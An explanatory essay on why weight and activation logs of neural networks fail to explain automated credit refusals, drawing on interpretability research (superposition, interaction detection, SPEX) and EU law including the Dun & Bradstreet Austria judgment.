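| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | approve |

The first network counts the changes. The second has one hidden unit that is active for people who have moved but kept their job and another for people who have changed jobs but not moved, and it refuses the applicant if either unit is active. For an applicant with both changes, the first network produces two positive activations that cancel in the output, while both hidden units of the second are inactive. Reordering or rescaling the hidden units can't turn one network into the other, because multiplying a unit's two incoming weights by a positive number can't give them opposite signs.

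The difference can matter when an input falls outside the table. Suppose the lenders start accepting fractions, and an applicant who divides her time between two homes and two jobs enters 0.5 for each. The first network gives ReLU(1) − 2 × ReLU(0) = 1 and refuses her, while the second gives 0 + 0 = 0 and approves her. Such differences can be dangerous in larger networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internal workings, warns that two models with identical behavior in tests may compute their answers in very different ways, one from robust features and the other from shortcuts that fail on new kinds of input.

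Even a single set of weights can support many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three units each, on the same function as the lender's. They tested every possible sub-network by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still gave the right answer every time. For each one, they looked for ways to interpret the units as logic gates, such as "both inputs are 1", that fitted the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per sub-network, about 45,500 in all, and most were incompatible with one another.

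These networks are tiny, and training one to compute several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations. But the problem remained in a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that worked. They point out that an account of a network can be useful without being unique, as long as it predicts what the network will do. That might satisfy an engineer, but an applicant could reasonably object if the lender picked one of 45,500 accounts and called it the reason for her refusal.

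### Units with several meanings

A person can describe the role of each hidden unit in both of the lenders' networks, but this is often impossible in large networks. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "is written in French". In a distributed representation, the network spreads each feature over many units, and each unit helps to represent many features. Superposition is a distributed representation with more features than units.

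Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how this can happen in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They generated lists of feature values. Each value was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A network compressed each list x into a shorter list h = Wx, then computed a reconstruction x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Training adjusted W and b to bring x′ close to x, giving more weight to errors on important features.

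With five features and two hidden numbers, the result depended on how often the features were zero. When they were never zero, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. When each was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. In similar experiments with twenty features and five hidden numbers, a version without the ReLU never kept more than five.

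The simplest case, with two features stored in one hidden number, shows why the ReLU matters. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and rebuilds the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.8 and both values are rebuilt correctly. They are also rebuilt correctly if x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 0.8, which makes h −0.8. But if both features are 1, h is 0 and both are rebuilt as 0. Features that are usually zero are seldom active together, so the network can store both and rarely make this error.

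The expressions ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) are also the hidden units of the second lender's network. That network approves people with both changes because a − b is 0 for them, as it is for people with neither. Giving the same output for both changes as for neither would be an error in the storage experiment, but here it is the lending rule.

When a network represents five features with two numbers, each number mixes several features, so neither a single activation nor a weight attached to it corresponds to one concept. But Elhage and colleagues cautioned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their results.

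*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) has since provided some evidence from real networks. It examined the output layers of four families of open language models with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. These models represent each of more than fifty thousand tokens with at most a few thousand numbers, so the directions for different tokens have to overlap. The average squared overlap was roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, as the paper's version of the toy model had predicted. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that these measurements concern the output layer and don't establish what happens in the rest of the network.

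In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, features occurred independently of one another, so any overlap between them was noise for the network to tolerate or filter out. Real features often occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) had networks store which words appeared in passages of internet text. They found that overlap between words that tend to occur together can help the network reconstruct which words appeared. The resulting arrangements include clusters of related words and circular patterns. Researchers had already seen both in real language models, but the earlier account did not explain them.

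It is also less clear that networks *compute* with more features than they have units, rather than just store them. Elhage and colleagues found a small example, a network that calculated absolute values. According to Shi and colleagues, a larger experiment by Braun and colleagues in 2025 seemed to show 50 hidden units computing 100 functions. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the target outputs contained an extra term, and the advantage disappeared when they removed it.

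A unit that responds to several unrelated features does not prove superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and cites a finding by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) that such units can form even when there are enough units for every feature to have its own. For example, the directions that represent two features might be at right angles to each other but not line up with individual units, so that each unit responds to both features. The cause hardly matters to someone reading a log, because the unit has no single meaning in either case.

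### A complete record of a microprocessor

Perhaps recording every activation as well as every weight would help. Neuroscientists have similarly hoped that enough data would let them understand how the brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this hope on a microprocessor, which engineers already understood completely.

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. A nearly identical chip ran Atari's game console. Another team had photographed the 6502 under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. A simulator built from this wiring could start up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. It produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second on the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording analyzed these data with standard methods from neuroscience.

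One method was to damage the chip and see what stopped working, much as neurologists study patients with brain injuries. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, for 1,560 it stopped all three games, for about 200 it stopped two, and for 186 it stopped only one. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and one game happens to need an operation during start-up that the others don't. Jonas and Kording therefore say it would be "grossly misleading" for a neuroscientist to conclude that some of the 186 are *Donkey Kong* transistors.

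The other methods did little better. The switching of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show directly helped set it. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity identified the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. These findings were correct but explained little about how the chip processes information.

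An engineering student understands the chip as a hierarchy in which transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders and registers, and these carry out instructions one after another. The methods didn't recover this hierarchy from the data, even though people had designed the chip that way. Jonas and Kording remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them, but nobody has a list of parts to search for in a trained network.

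The study covered only the start-up of three games, and Jonas and Kording think that damaging transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They blame the methods and don't claim that the chip was impossible to understand. Researchers have since developed methods specifically for neural networks, with some success. But the microprocessor study is a clear case of people competently analyzing a complete and accurate record of a machine without learning how it worked.

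### What the weights determine

A defender of logging might correctly reply that the weights fix the output for every possible input, and so determine how the network treats new addresses. They even determine what each lender's network does with the input (0.5, 0.5), which the four yes/no decisions do not.

But a record can determine a fact without letting a person learn it. The rules of Go are short, and they determine who would win from any position if both sides played perfectly, but nobody can tell who that is by reading them. Lillicrap and Kording compare Go with tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but needs only three rules for unbeatable play. Nobody has found a similarly compact set of rules for unbeatable play in Go, despite a long tradition of instructional books. Neural networks play Go better than the world champions, but nobody can put the networks' weights into words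 either.

Lillicrap and Kording suspect that most networks with human-like abilities resemble Go in this respect, because the world they learn from is full of details that don't reduce to a few principles. They report that engineers couldn't readily shrink networks for classifying photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and that people couldn't understand the shrunken versions. They allow that somebody may one day find a language for describing what such networks do. Their conjecture is about whole networks, and a single decision may have a short explanation even if the network doesn't. For the refused applicant, the explanation would be that she had a new address and an old job, and that changing either one would have got her the loan. The weights determine this, but someone has to work it out from them.

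She may also want to know why the network learned the −2, which the weights don't show. Suppose one bank trains its network on records of who repaid, and another trains an identical network on the past decisions of a loan officer who distrusted people with exactly one change. If the two sets of examples contain the same numbers, and training starts from the same weights, both banks end up with the same network. The −2 reflects borrowers' behavior at the first bank and the officer's prejudice at the second, but the logs of the two refusals would contain the same inputs, weights and outputs.

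## What do interactions between inputs do to the idea of a main reason?

A refused applicant usually wants to know the main reason. On the points scorecard, the main reason was the missed payment, which added more points than anything else. In the two-input network, a new address has no fixed effect that the lender could compare with the effect of a new job.

### Two inputs

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Write f(a, b) for the output, with the address first and the job second. For someone with a new job, the effect of a new address is f(1,1) − f(0,1). For someone with an old job, it is f(1,0) − f(0,0). The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

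f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

On the scorecard, the interaction between address and job for applicants with one missed payment is 6 − 5 − 4 + 3 = 0, because a new address adds two points whatever the job. For the lender's network, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. A new address raises the output from 0 to 1 for someone with an old job but lowers it from 1 to 0 for someone with a new job.

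So whether a new address counts for or against an applicant depends on whether they have also changed jobs. It counts against the refused applicant but in favor of one who has changed jobs too. Averaging the two effects, +1 and −1, gives 0, which suggests the address is irrelevant even though changing it would reverse the decision for every applicant.

The second lender's network has different hidden units but the same four outputs. Its interaction is therefore also −2, even though none of its weights is −2, because the interaction depends only on the function the network computes.

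The scorecard's decisions also have interactions, although its scores do not. Someone with an old job is approved with only a missed payment (3 points) or only a new address (2 points), but refused with both. Counting refusal as 1 and approval as 0, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. This is a milder problem than the network's, because extra points can never turn a refusal into an approval, so a new address either counts against an applicant or makes no difference.

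It is also partly a matter of convention how much of an output belongs to single inputs and how much to the pair. For yes/no inputs, the lender's network computes

y = a + b − 2ab

which starts from an applicant with neither change and gives each change an effect of +1. But we could also code each input as s or t, equal to 1 for no change and −1 for a change. The same four outputs are then

y = ½ − ½st

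and neither input has any effect of its own. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) points out that the rules "both" and "at least one" have the same ambiguity, since each equals the lender's "exactly one" rule, suitably weighted, plus effects of single inputs.

### From pairs to larger groups

Suppose the lender adds a third input, c = 1 for a new phone number, and refuses anyone with an odd number of changes. The output is now

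y = a + b + c − 2ab − 2ac − 2bc + 4abc

and the largest coefficient belongs to all three inputs together. Any function of n yes/no inputs has an expansion like this:

f = m₀ + Σ mᵢxᵢ + Σ mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + … + m₁₂…ₙx₁x₂…xₙ

The function can be written as a sum of a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair, and so on up to a single term for all the inputs. The number of inputs in a term is its order. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the coefficients. The coefficient of a group of inputs is found by running the function once for every subset of the group, with the inputs in that subset set to 1 and all others set to 0. The outputs are then added up, with a minus sign on each one whose subset leaves out an odd number of the group's inputs. For a pair, this gives the four-part formula above.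 For the three changes, it takes eight runs and gives a coefficient of 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 0 = 4.

Each input is either in a group or not, so there are 2ⁿ terms, counting the constant.

| Inputs | Pairs | Groups of three | All terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A computer listing a billion terms a second would need about 40 trillion years to list the terms for 100 inputs. The number of terms equals the number of possible applicants, so the full expansion is no shorter than a table of every decision. The expansion helps only if most of its coefficients are zero or close to zero.

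### How layers build high-order terms

A weighted sum contains no interactions. Interactions arise when a unit applies its activation function. In the lender's network, h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 if both changes are present and 0 otherwise, so for yes/no inputs it equals the product ab. The other hidden unit, ReLU(a + b), contributes no interaction because its sum is never negative, so the ReLU doesn't change it.

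Later layers can combine these results with further inputs. If the lender feeds y and the phone number c into a second copy of the same network, that copy computes the three-input rule above. Each further copy adds one input and two hidden units for the calculation. Nine copies handle ten inputs with eighteen such units, and the expansion then has a nonzero coefficient for each of the 1,023 possible groups of inputs. The coefficient for all ten inputs together is −512.

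Depth matters even more when the inputs are numbers that can take any value. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) proves that a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2ⁿ units to multiply n numbers, which is 1,024 units for ten numbers. A deep network can multiply them in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (2017) proves that for certain natural classes of polynomials, the number of units a deep network needs grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

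These results establish that a deep network can represent high-order interactions cheaply. Whether training produces them is a question for experiments.

### Interactions in networks trained on tables of data

For *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* (2016), Sirignano, Sadhwani and Giesecke trained a deep network on records of more than 120 million US mortgages. Of all the variables, unemployment in the borrower's state had the greatest explanatory power. But the effect of a change in unemployment depended strongly on how high it already was, and it varied significantly between borrowers. Unemployment could fairly be called the main factor across all the mortgages, but a particular borrower still wouldn't know how much it mattered in her case.

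Neural interaction detection, an early method, uses a network's weights to find interactions between inputs. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) defines interactions in a way that also covers inputs that aren't yes/no. A group of inputs interacts if the function cannot be written as a sum of parts that each leave out at least one member of the group. In x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), for example, x₁ and x₂ interact, and so do x₂, x₃ and x₄.

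Inputs can interact only if they reach the same hidden unit. For each unit in the first hidden layer, the method takes the smallest weight from any input in the group, ignoring signs, and multiplies it by an estimate of the unit's influence on the output. It then adds up the results. For the address and the job, the score is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 in the first lender's network and 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 in the second's. The interaction is −2 in both, so these scores are better for ranking groups within one network than for measuring an effect.

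Tsang and colleagues tested the method on ten made-up functions whose interactions they knew. On average, it ranked interacting pairs of inputs above non-interacting pairs 92% of the time, against 87% for the best earlier method they tried. On real data, they added the top-ranked groups of inputs to a model that otherwise had only single-input effects, until it predicted about as well as a network that could use any interaction.

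| Data | Inputs | Groups needed | Average inputs per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Hourly bike rentals | 12 | 12 | 4.7 |
| Signs of a Higgs boson | 30 | 11 | 4 |
| Telling letters A–M from N–Z | 16 | 1 | 16 |

A short list of interactions works best for house prices, where the top pair was longitude and latitude. That pair is easy to understand because longitude alone does little to locate a house. The list for letters is even shorter, but its one entry contains all sixteen inputs, and explaining how they combine would mean describing the whole network again.

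### Interactions in language models

Reading weights suits small networks. For language models, researchers usually hide parts of the input and watch how the output changes. If a film review says "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that give every word a single score credit "never" and "fails" separately for the positive sentiment, although the praise comes from the two together. A researcher could test all 64 masked versions of this six-word sentence, but could not do this for a long review.

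Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, get around this by assuming that only a few interactions are large. They write the model's output in the plus-and-minus form used above for ½ − ½st. Their software chooses masks so that the many possible terms add up into a small number of totals. If a total contains only one large term, shifting the masks flips its sign in a pattern that identifies the words in that term. The software decodes the pattern with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. They set it up for groups of up to about five inputs. At their largest setting, an input of 1,000 to 2,000 words required about 43,000 runs of the model.

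The fit is how much of the variation in the output, over random masks, the chosen terms could reproduce, with 1 being perfect. The last column gives the result for LIME, which uses a single score per input and no interactions.

| Task | Input length | Terms kept, on average | Fit of SPEX | Fit of LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
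| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions on a paragraph | 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Questions on a paragraph | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Questions on several articles | 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Questions on several articles | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Interactions matter here, especially for questions that require the model to combine facts. But on the longer question-answering inputs, SPEX leaves between a third and a half of the variation unexplained. The rest could come from many small interactions, larger groups than SPEX looks for, or something else. Kang and colleagues say the method can fail if the interactions aren't sparse.

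The groups SPEX finds can still be informative. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. A method that gives each word its own score attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever", which together suggest the original puzzle. Kang and colleagues think the model may have learned that puzzle too closely.

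*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold. When a group of inputs has a large joint term, smaller groups within it usually do too. If three words have a large joint term, for instance, so do pairs of those words, usually. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so the method trains a set of trees to imitate the language model on masked inputs and takes the interactions from the trees. In tests on film reviews and image captions, about 200 terms were enough to match the fit of the full set of trees. The two question-answering tests used models with 8 billion parameters, with inputs of 256 to 512 words in one and 64 to 128 sentences in the other.

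The lender's rule is hard for this method. In the plus-and-minus form, the rule has a pair term and no single-input terms, so a tree that picks one input at a time gains nothing from picking either one alone. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that trees do worse on functions like this.

The newest of these methods, ProxySHAP, also learns from trees but can then correct their errors. Thies and colleagues tested it on 54 datasets, where it estimated interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX. They could run every combination to check the answers only when an input had at most 25 parts. ProxySHAP can estimate interactions between pairs among more than a thousand inputs, but the correction gets noisier as groups get larger, and they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs.

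### Is a short list enough?

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) provides the best argument for short lists. It examines image classifiers, a classifier of 3D shapes, and language models with up to about 14 billion parameters. It expands a model's output into two kinds of term, one that counts when all the parts in a group are visible and one that counts when at least one is. An input with ten parts has about two thousand possible terms. Depending on the model, an average of only 10 to 79 terms had a noticeable effect, and the top 100 reproduced the outputs almost perfectly, with a fit of 0.997.

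Other papers support this. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) typically finds no more than about 50 notable interactions per input, and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) closely reproduces language models' outputs with the top 3% or 5% of terms. So most possible interactions among a handful of input parts seem negligible in these kinds of model.

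It is much less clear that a few interactions are enough to account for the output when whole inputs are considered. Zhang and colleagues varied only nine or ten selected parts of each input, such as phrases from a prompt, and kept the rest fixed. SPEX, which applied masking across whole reviews and articles, got a much poorer fit. Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of interactions, but the proof assumes that, on average, the output rises steadily as more of the input becomes visible. They report that this assumption holds for most of the inputs they tested. It fails for the ten-input version of the lender's rule, whose output alternates between 0 and 1 as changes are added. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) lists a further condition, that the network doesn't rely on extremely high-order interactions, but whether it does is part of what one would like to find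 out.

The number of terms also depends on the notation. The ten-input rule has 1,023 terms when the inputs are written as zeros and ones, but only two when they are written as plus or minus one, because the rule is then a half minus half the product of all ten inputs. Zhang and colleagues accept that their representation of what a network does is not the only possible one.

An approximation can also fit well on average but have a large error on the unmasked text, which is the text the model based its decision on. Suppose a term takes effect only when ten particular words are all present. If each word has an even chance of being masked, all ten remain in about one masked version in a thousand, so leaving out the term hardly affects the average fit. But the unmasked text contains all ten words, so the approximation misses the term's full effect there.

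Fifty or two hundred terms are far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰, but still a lot for someone to read in a refusal letter. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both acknowledge that people find interactions hard to work through. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that one of the main checks on SPEX compared its groups with passages that people had marked as relevant. Those people didn't say how the passages combined, so the comparison can't show whether the interactions match the way people think.

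The combination of the applicant's new address and old job is the only entry needed to explain why she was refused the loan. But the lender can't call the new address alone the main reason, because the applicant would get the loan with that same address if she changed jobs.

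## What must an explanation supply that the record lacks?

The lender could tell the refused applicant, "We refused you because you have a new address and an old job. If both had been new, or both old, we would have approved you." This explanation contains much less information than the log, which has every weight and setting, but it includes what she wants to know. To write it, someone would have to run the network on two hypothetical applicants.

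An explanation of a decision should identify which inputs mattered, what change would have altered the outcome, and why similar cases had different outcomes. It should also be faithful, intelligible and usable to contest the decision.

### Where the six requirements come from

The first three are questions that American law already asks of human decision-makers. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, define an explanation as a description, in terms a person can follow, of how a decision-maker took a particular set of inputs and reached a particular conclusion. This excludes general accounts of how a system works, such as a description of its training. They say an explanation should answer at least one of these questions:

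1. What were the main factors in the decision? In a custody case, people may want to confirm that the judge considered the child's interests.
2. Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? This helps when a decision-maker could use a fact either properly or improperly, such as an applicant's race in college admissions.
3. Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one? A bank may reasonably consider income, but people might object if it relied on income to different degrees in similar cases.

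One answer may be enough in court, where both sides know what the dispute is about. The refused applicant needs all three, because a single true answer can lead her to a false conclusion. If the lender tells her only that she would have got the loan at her old address, she will assume that a new address always counts against people. She then can't understand why a neighbor who changed both home and job got a loan.

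Fourth, the explanation must be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes the computation that produced the decision. Readers can find an explanation plausible even if it isn't faithful. Suppose the letter said that people who have just moved are harder to trace if they stop paying. Most applicants would believe this, and it may be true of borrowers. But the network approves people who have changed both home and job, who are presumably even harder to trace, so the letter's reason is probably not the one behind the decision. Faithfulness has to be measured by comparing the explanation with what the model does, because asking readers whether it makes sense to them measures only its plausibility.

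The human standard of explanation is not very high. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that people are notoriously inaccurate when they give reasons after the fact. They recommend holding AI systems to a similar standard for now, which they think is usually technically feasible, though sometimes onerous.

Fifth, the explanation should make sense to the person who receives it. An engineer might accept the network's formula, but an applicant needs words. She probably also has a comparison in mind when she asks why the lender refused her, and knowing it helps the lender choose what to mention. If she is comparing herself with a friend who made both changes, the relevant fact is her old job, but if the friend made neither, it is her new address.

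Sixth, she must be able to use the explanation to contest the decision. She might argue that the lender had the wrong data, that it misapplied its own rule, or that the rule is unfair or unlawful. Each argument needs different information, and the third usually needs the most.

Nobody could meet all six requirements for every decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that experienced doctors would have time for fewer patients if they had to explain every diagnosis to a colleague. They find that society generally demands an explanation when three conditions hold: the decision affects someone else, knowing whether it was wrong would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect that it was. A loan refusal easily meets the first two, but the third is harder for an applicant to show. Hearing about the neighbor would give her a reason for suspicion, but she may never hear because lenders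 don't publish their decisions. That seems a good argument for giving refused applicants an explanation without first requiring them to show grounds for suspicion.

### Checking the applicant's log

The log of the refusal, with a = 1 and b = 0, does badly on most of the list.

| Requirement | What the log offers | What the applicant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered | both inputs, with no sign of which mattered | the combination of a new address and an old job |
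| What change would have altered the outcome | one decision and no alternatives | an old address or a new job |
| Why similar cases differ | no other cases | the fact that two changes lead to approval |
| Faithful | correct numbers, but no account of how they led to the refusal | an account that matches what the network does |
| Intelligible | eight weights and biases | a sentence or two |
| Usable to contest the decision | a way to spot wrong data | the rule, so that she can dispute it |

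A second log would help when the two cases are similar. If the lender also showed her the log of an applicant with both changes, she would see that the two inputs differ only in b. The network always gives the same output for the same input, so the job must account for the different results. But with thirty inputs, two applicants might differ on a dozen, and the logs wouldn't show which differences mattered.

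The row on faithfulness is unfavorable to the log, even though every number in the log is correct, because the log doesn't show how the inputs led to the refusal. Readers have to infer that themselves, and the natural inference, that a new address counts against an applicant, is false for this network.

Even the log's main strength, exposing errors in the data, depends partly on an explanation. Suppose the applicant had changed jobs and a clerk missed it. The log shows b = 0, so she can see the mistake. Correcting it would get her the loan, but she may well keep quiet if she thinks a new job could only hurt her chances, as it would on the scorecard.

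### A phone contract at ten euros a month

A court in Vienna had to decide how much of such a record a company must hand over. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is now the main authority on explaining automated decisions under EU data-protection law.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. The article entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data-protection authority ordered D&B to provide this information. D&B went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret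 it didn't have to disclose more than it already had.

D&B had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting" in her score. In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this did not let her understand how D&B had arrived at the score. D&B gave her nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had already done enough. CK challenged the city's decision. The Vienna court then needed to know exactly what D&B owed her, so it appointed an expert. The expert's minimum list was:

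- the personal data that D&B had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that D&B had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted D&B to provide a list of the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether the explanation was accurate.

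This list is close to a log of inputs and parameters, with some other people's results added. If the formula was a plain sum, as "equal weighting" may suggest, the list would have explained the score about as well as the scorecard's log explains a refusal. CK could even have seen from the intervals how much her data had to change before her score changed. With a deep network, the same list would have given her a very long formula and probably no separate value for each factor.

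The Vienna court had reason to want a way to check what D&B had told CK, because it appeared not to describe the actual decision. The information D&B gave her indicated very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The referring court asked the Court of Justice what makes information "meaningful". It asked whether CK had to receive the parameters, their influence on her rating and an explanation of why she got that rating. It also asked whether the information had to be good enough for her to challenge the decision in a "real, profound and promising way", and whether it had to let her verify that the decision had been based on what D&B told her. The remaining questions concerned trade secrets and other people's data.

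### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR provides "a genuine right to an explanation". Lawyers had debated for years whether this right existed, because the GDPR mentions an explanation only in its preamble. The Court based its decision on the article's wording, context and purpose. The main purpose is to let people use their rights under Article 22 to contest certain automated decisions and express their point of view on them. Those rights can't fully protect someone who doesn't understand the reasons for the decision.

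Under paragraph 58, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, and do so in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement of faithfulness, so even a clear account of some other procedure wouldn't be enough.

Under paragraph 59, neither "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step is enough to comply, because neither is concise and intelligible. A parameter log supplies the formula and a replay that prints every activation supplies the steps, so a company that handed over both would still owe the person an explanation.

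Paragraph 60 of the judgment draws on guidelines from European data-protection authorities, which tell companies to find simple ways to communicate the rationale or criteria behind a decision, without necessarily disclosing the full algorithm. Under paragraph 61, the person must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and the complexity of the processing is no excuse. A lender therefore can't avoid explaining a decision by choosing a network that nobody understands. But the judgment doesn't say what the lender should do if no short account of its network would be true.

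The most practical guidance is in paragraph 62. In a case like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, but the paragraph leaves that decision to the court. Such a counterfactual explanation matches the second of Doshi-Velez and colleagues' questions. The lender's letter would do well under this test because it describes both changes that would have reversed the refusal. A letter that mentioned only the address might also pass, but it would give the applicant a false idea of the rule.

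The Court of Justice gave CK only part of the means of verification that the Vienna court had in mind. She has a right to see her personal data and check them for errors, under a different part of Article 15. If the assessment that led to the refusal differs from the one D&B described to her, she is entitled to see the real one and to have D&B explain how it reached that result. The Court requires an explanation to be true, but it did not require D&B to give her the list of other people's scores, and it gives people who receive an explanation no direct way to check it.

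The ruling on trade secrets helps a little with this. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or someone else's personal data, must give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law doesn't allow this. Someone outside the company can therefore look at the protected material, but if it is a file of weights, a judge will find it as hard to read as CK would.

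### Two further duties in EU law

The GDPR right covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing. If a loan officer makes the final decision after looking at a model's estimate, the applicant may have to rely on other laws, such as *Article 86* of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, or Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit. Member states must apply their national versions of the directive from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023).

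| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer credit, Article 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | those with such effects that rest on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III | credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data |
| Who must explain | the company responsible for the data processing | the deployer, such as the lender | the creditor |
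| What they must explain | the procedure and principles actually applied | the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision |
| Right to challenge | human intervention, a chance to respond, and a right to contest | none in this Article | human intervention, a chance to respond, and a review of the assessment and decision |

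Article 86 applies when the person believes the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. It excludes the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III and allows other EU or national laws to make exceptions. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a refused applicant would probably use the GDPR after a fully automated decision and Article 86 after one in which a person took part.

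A good record can largely meet the duty to explain "the role of the AI system". For instance, Huynh and colleagues' audit trail for application 48 showed that an officer overruled the model's recommendation, which describes the model's role fairly well. But it left out the officer's reasons, which would be the "main elements of the decision".

If the model's output decides the case, the reasons for that output ought to be among the main elements of the decision that the lender must explain. But Article 86 doesn't mention the system's logic, and a lender might argue that it has complied by saying it relied mainly on a credit model. The lender also has this duty even if another company built the model and the lender knows only its inputs and outputs.

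There is also some doubt about when the right takes effect in practice. Article 113 of the EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026, postpones both the logging duty and Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that it has no "high-risk" system to explain until December 2027. A court might well reject that argument, because it would leave the right with almost nothing to apply to until then.

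Article 18 of the credit directive requires lenders to tell rejected applicants if the assessment used automated processing, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. It also requires lenders to document the information they base an assessment on, and separately requires an explanation, so keeping the record can't count as explaining.

The directive also gives applicants some grounds for a challenge. Lenders may use only relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and they may not take it from social networks. If the lender's letter mentions her new address, the applicant can ask whether moving house is a financial circumstance. If it states the rule, she can also ask why somebody who has moved becomes a better risk by changing jobs too, an objection she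 couldn't easily raise without an explanation.

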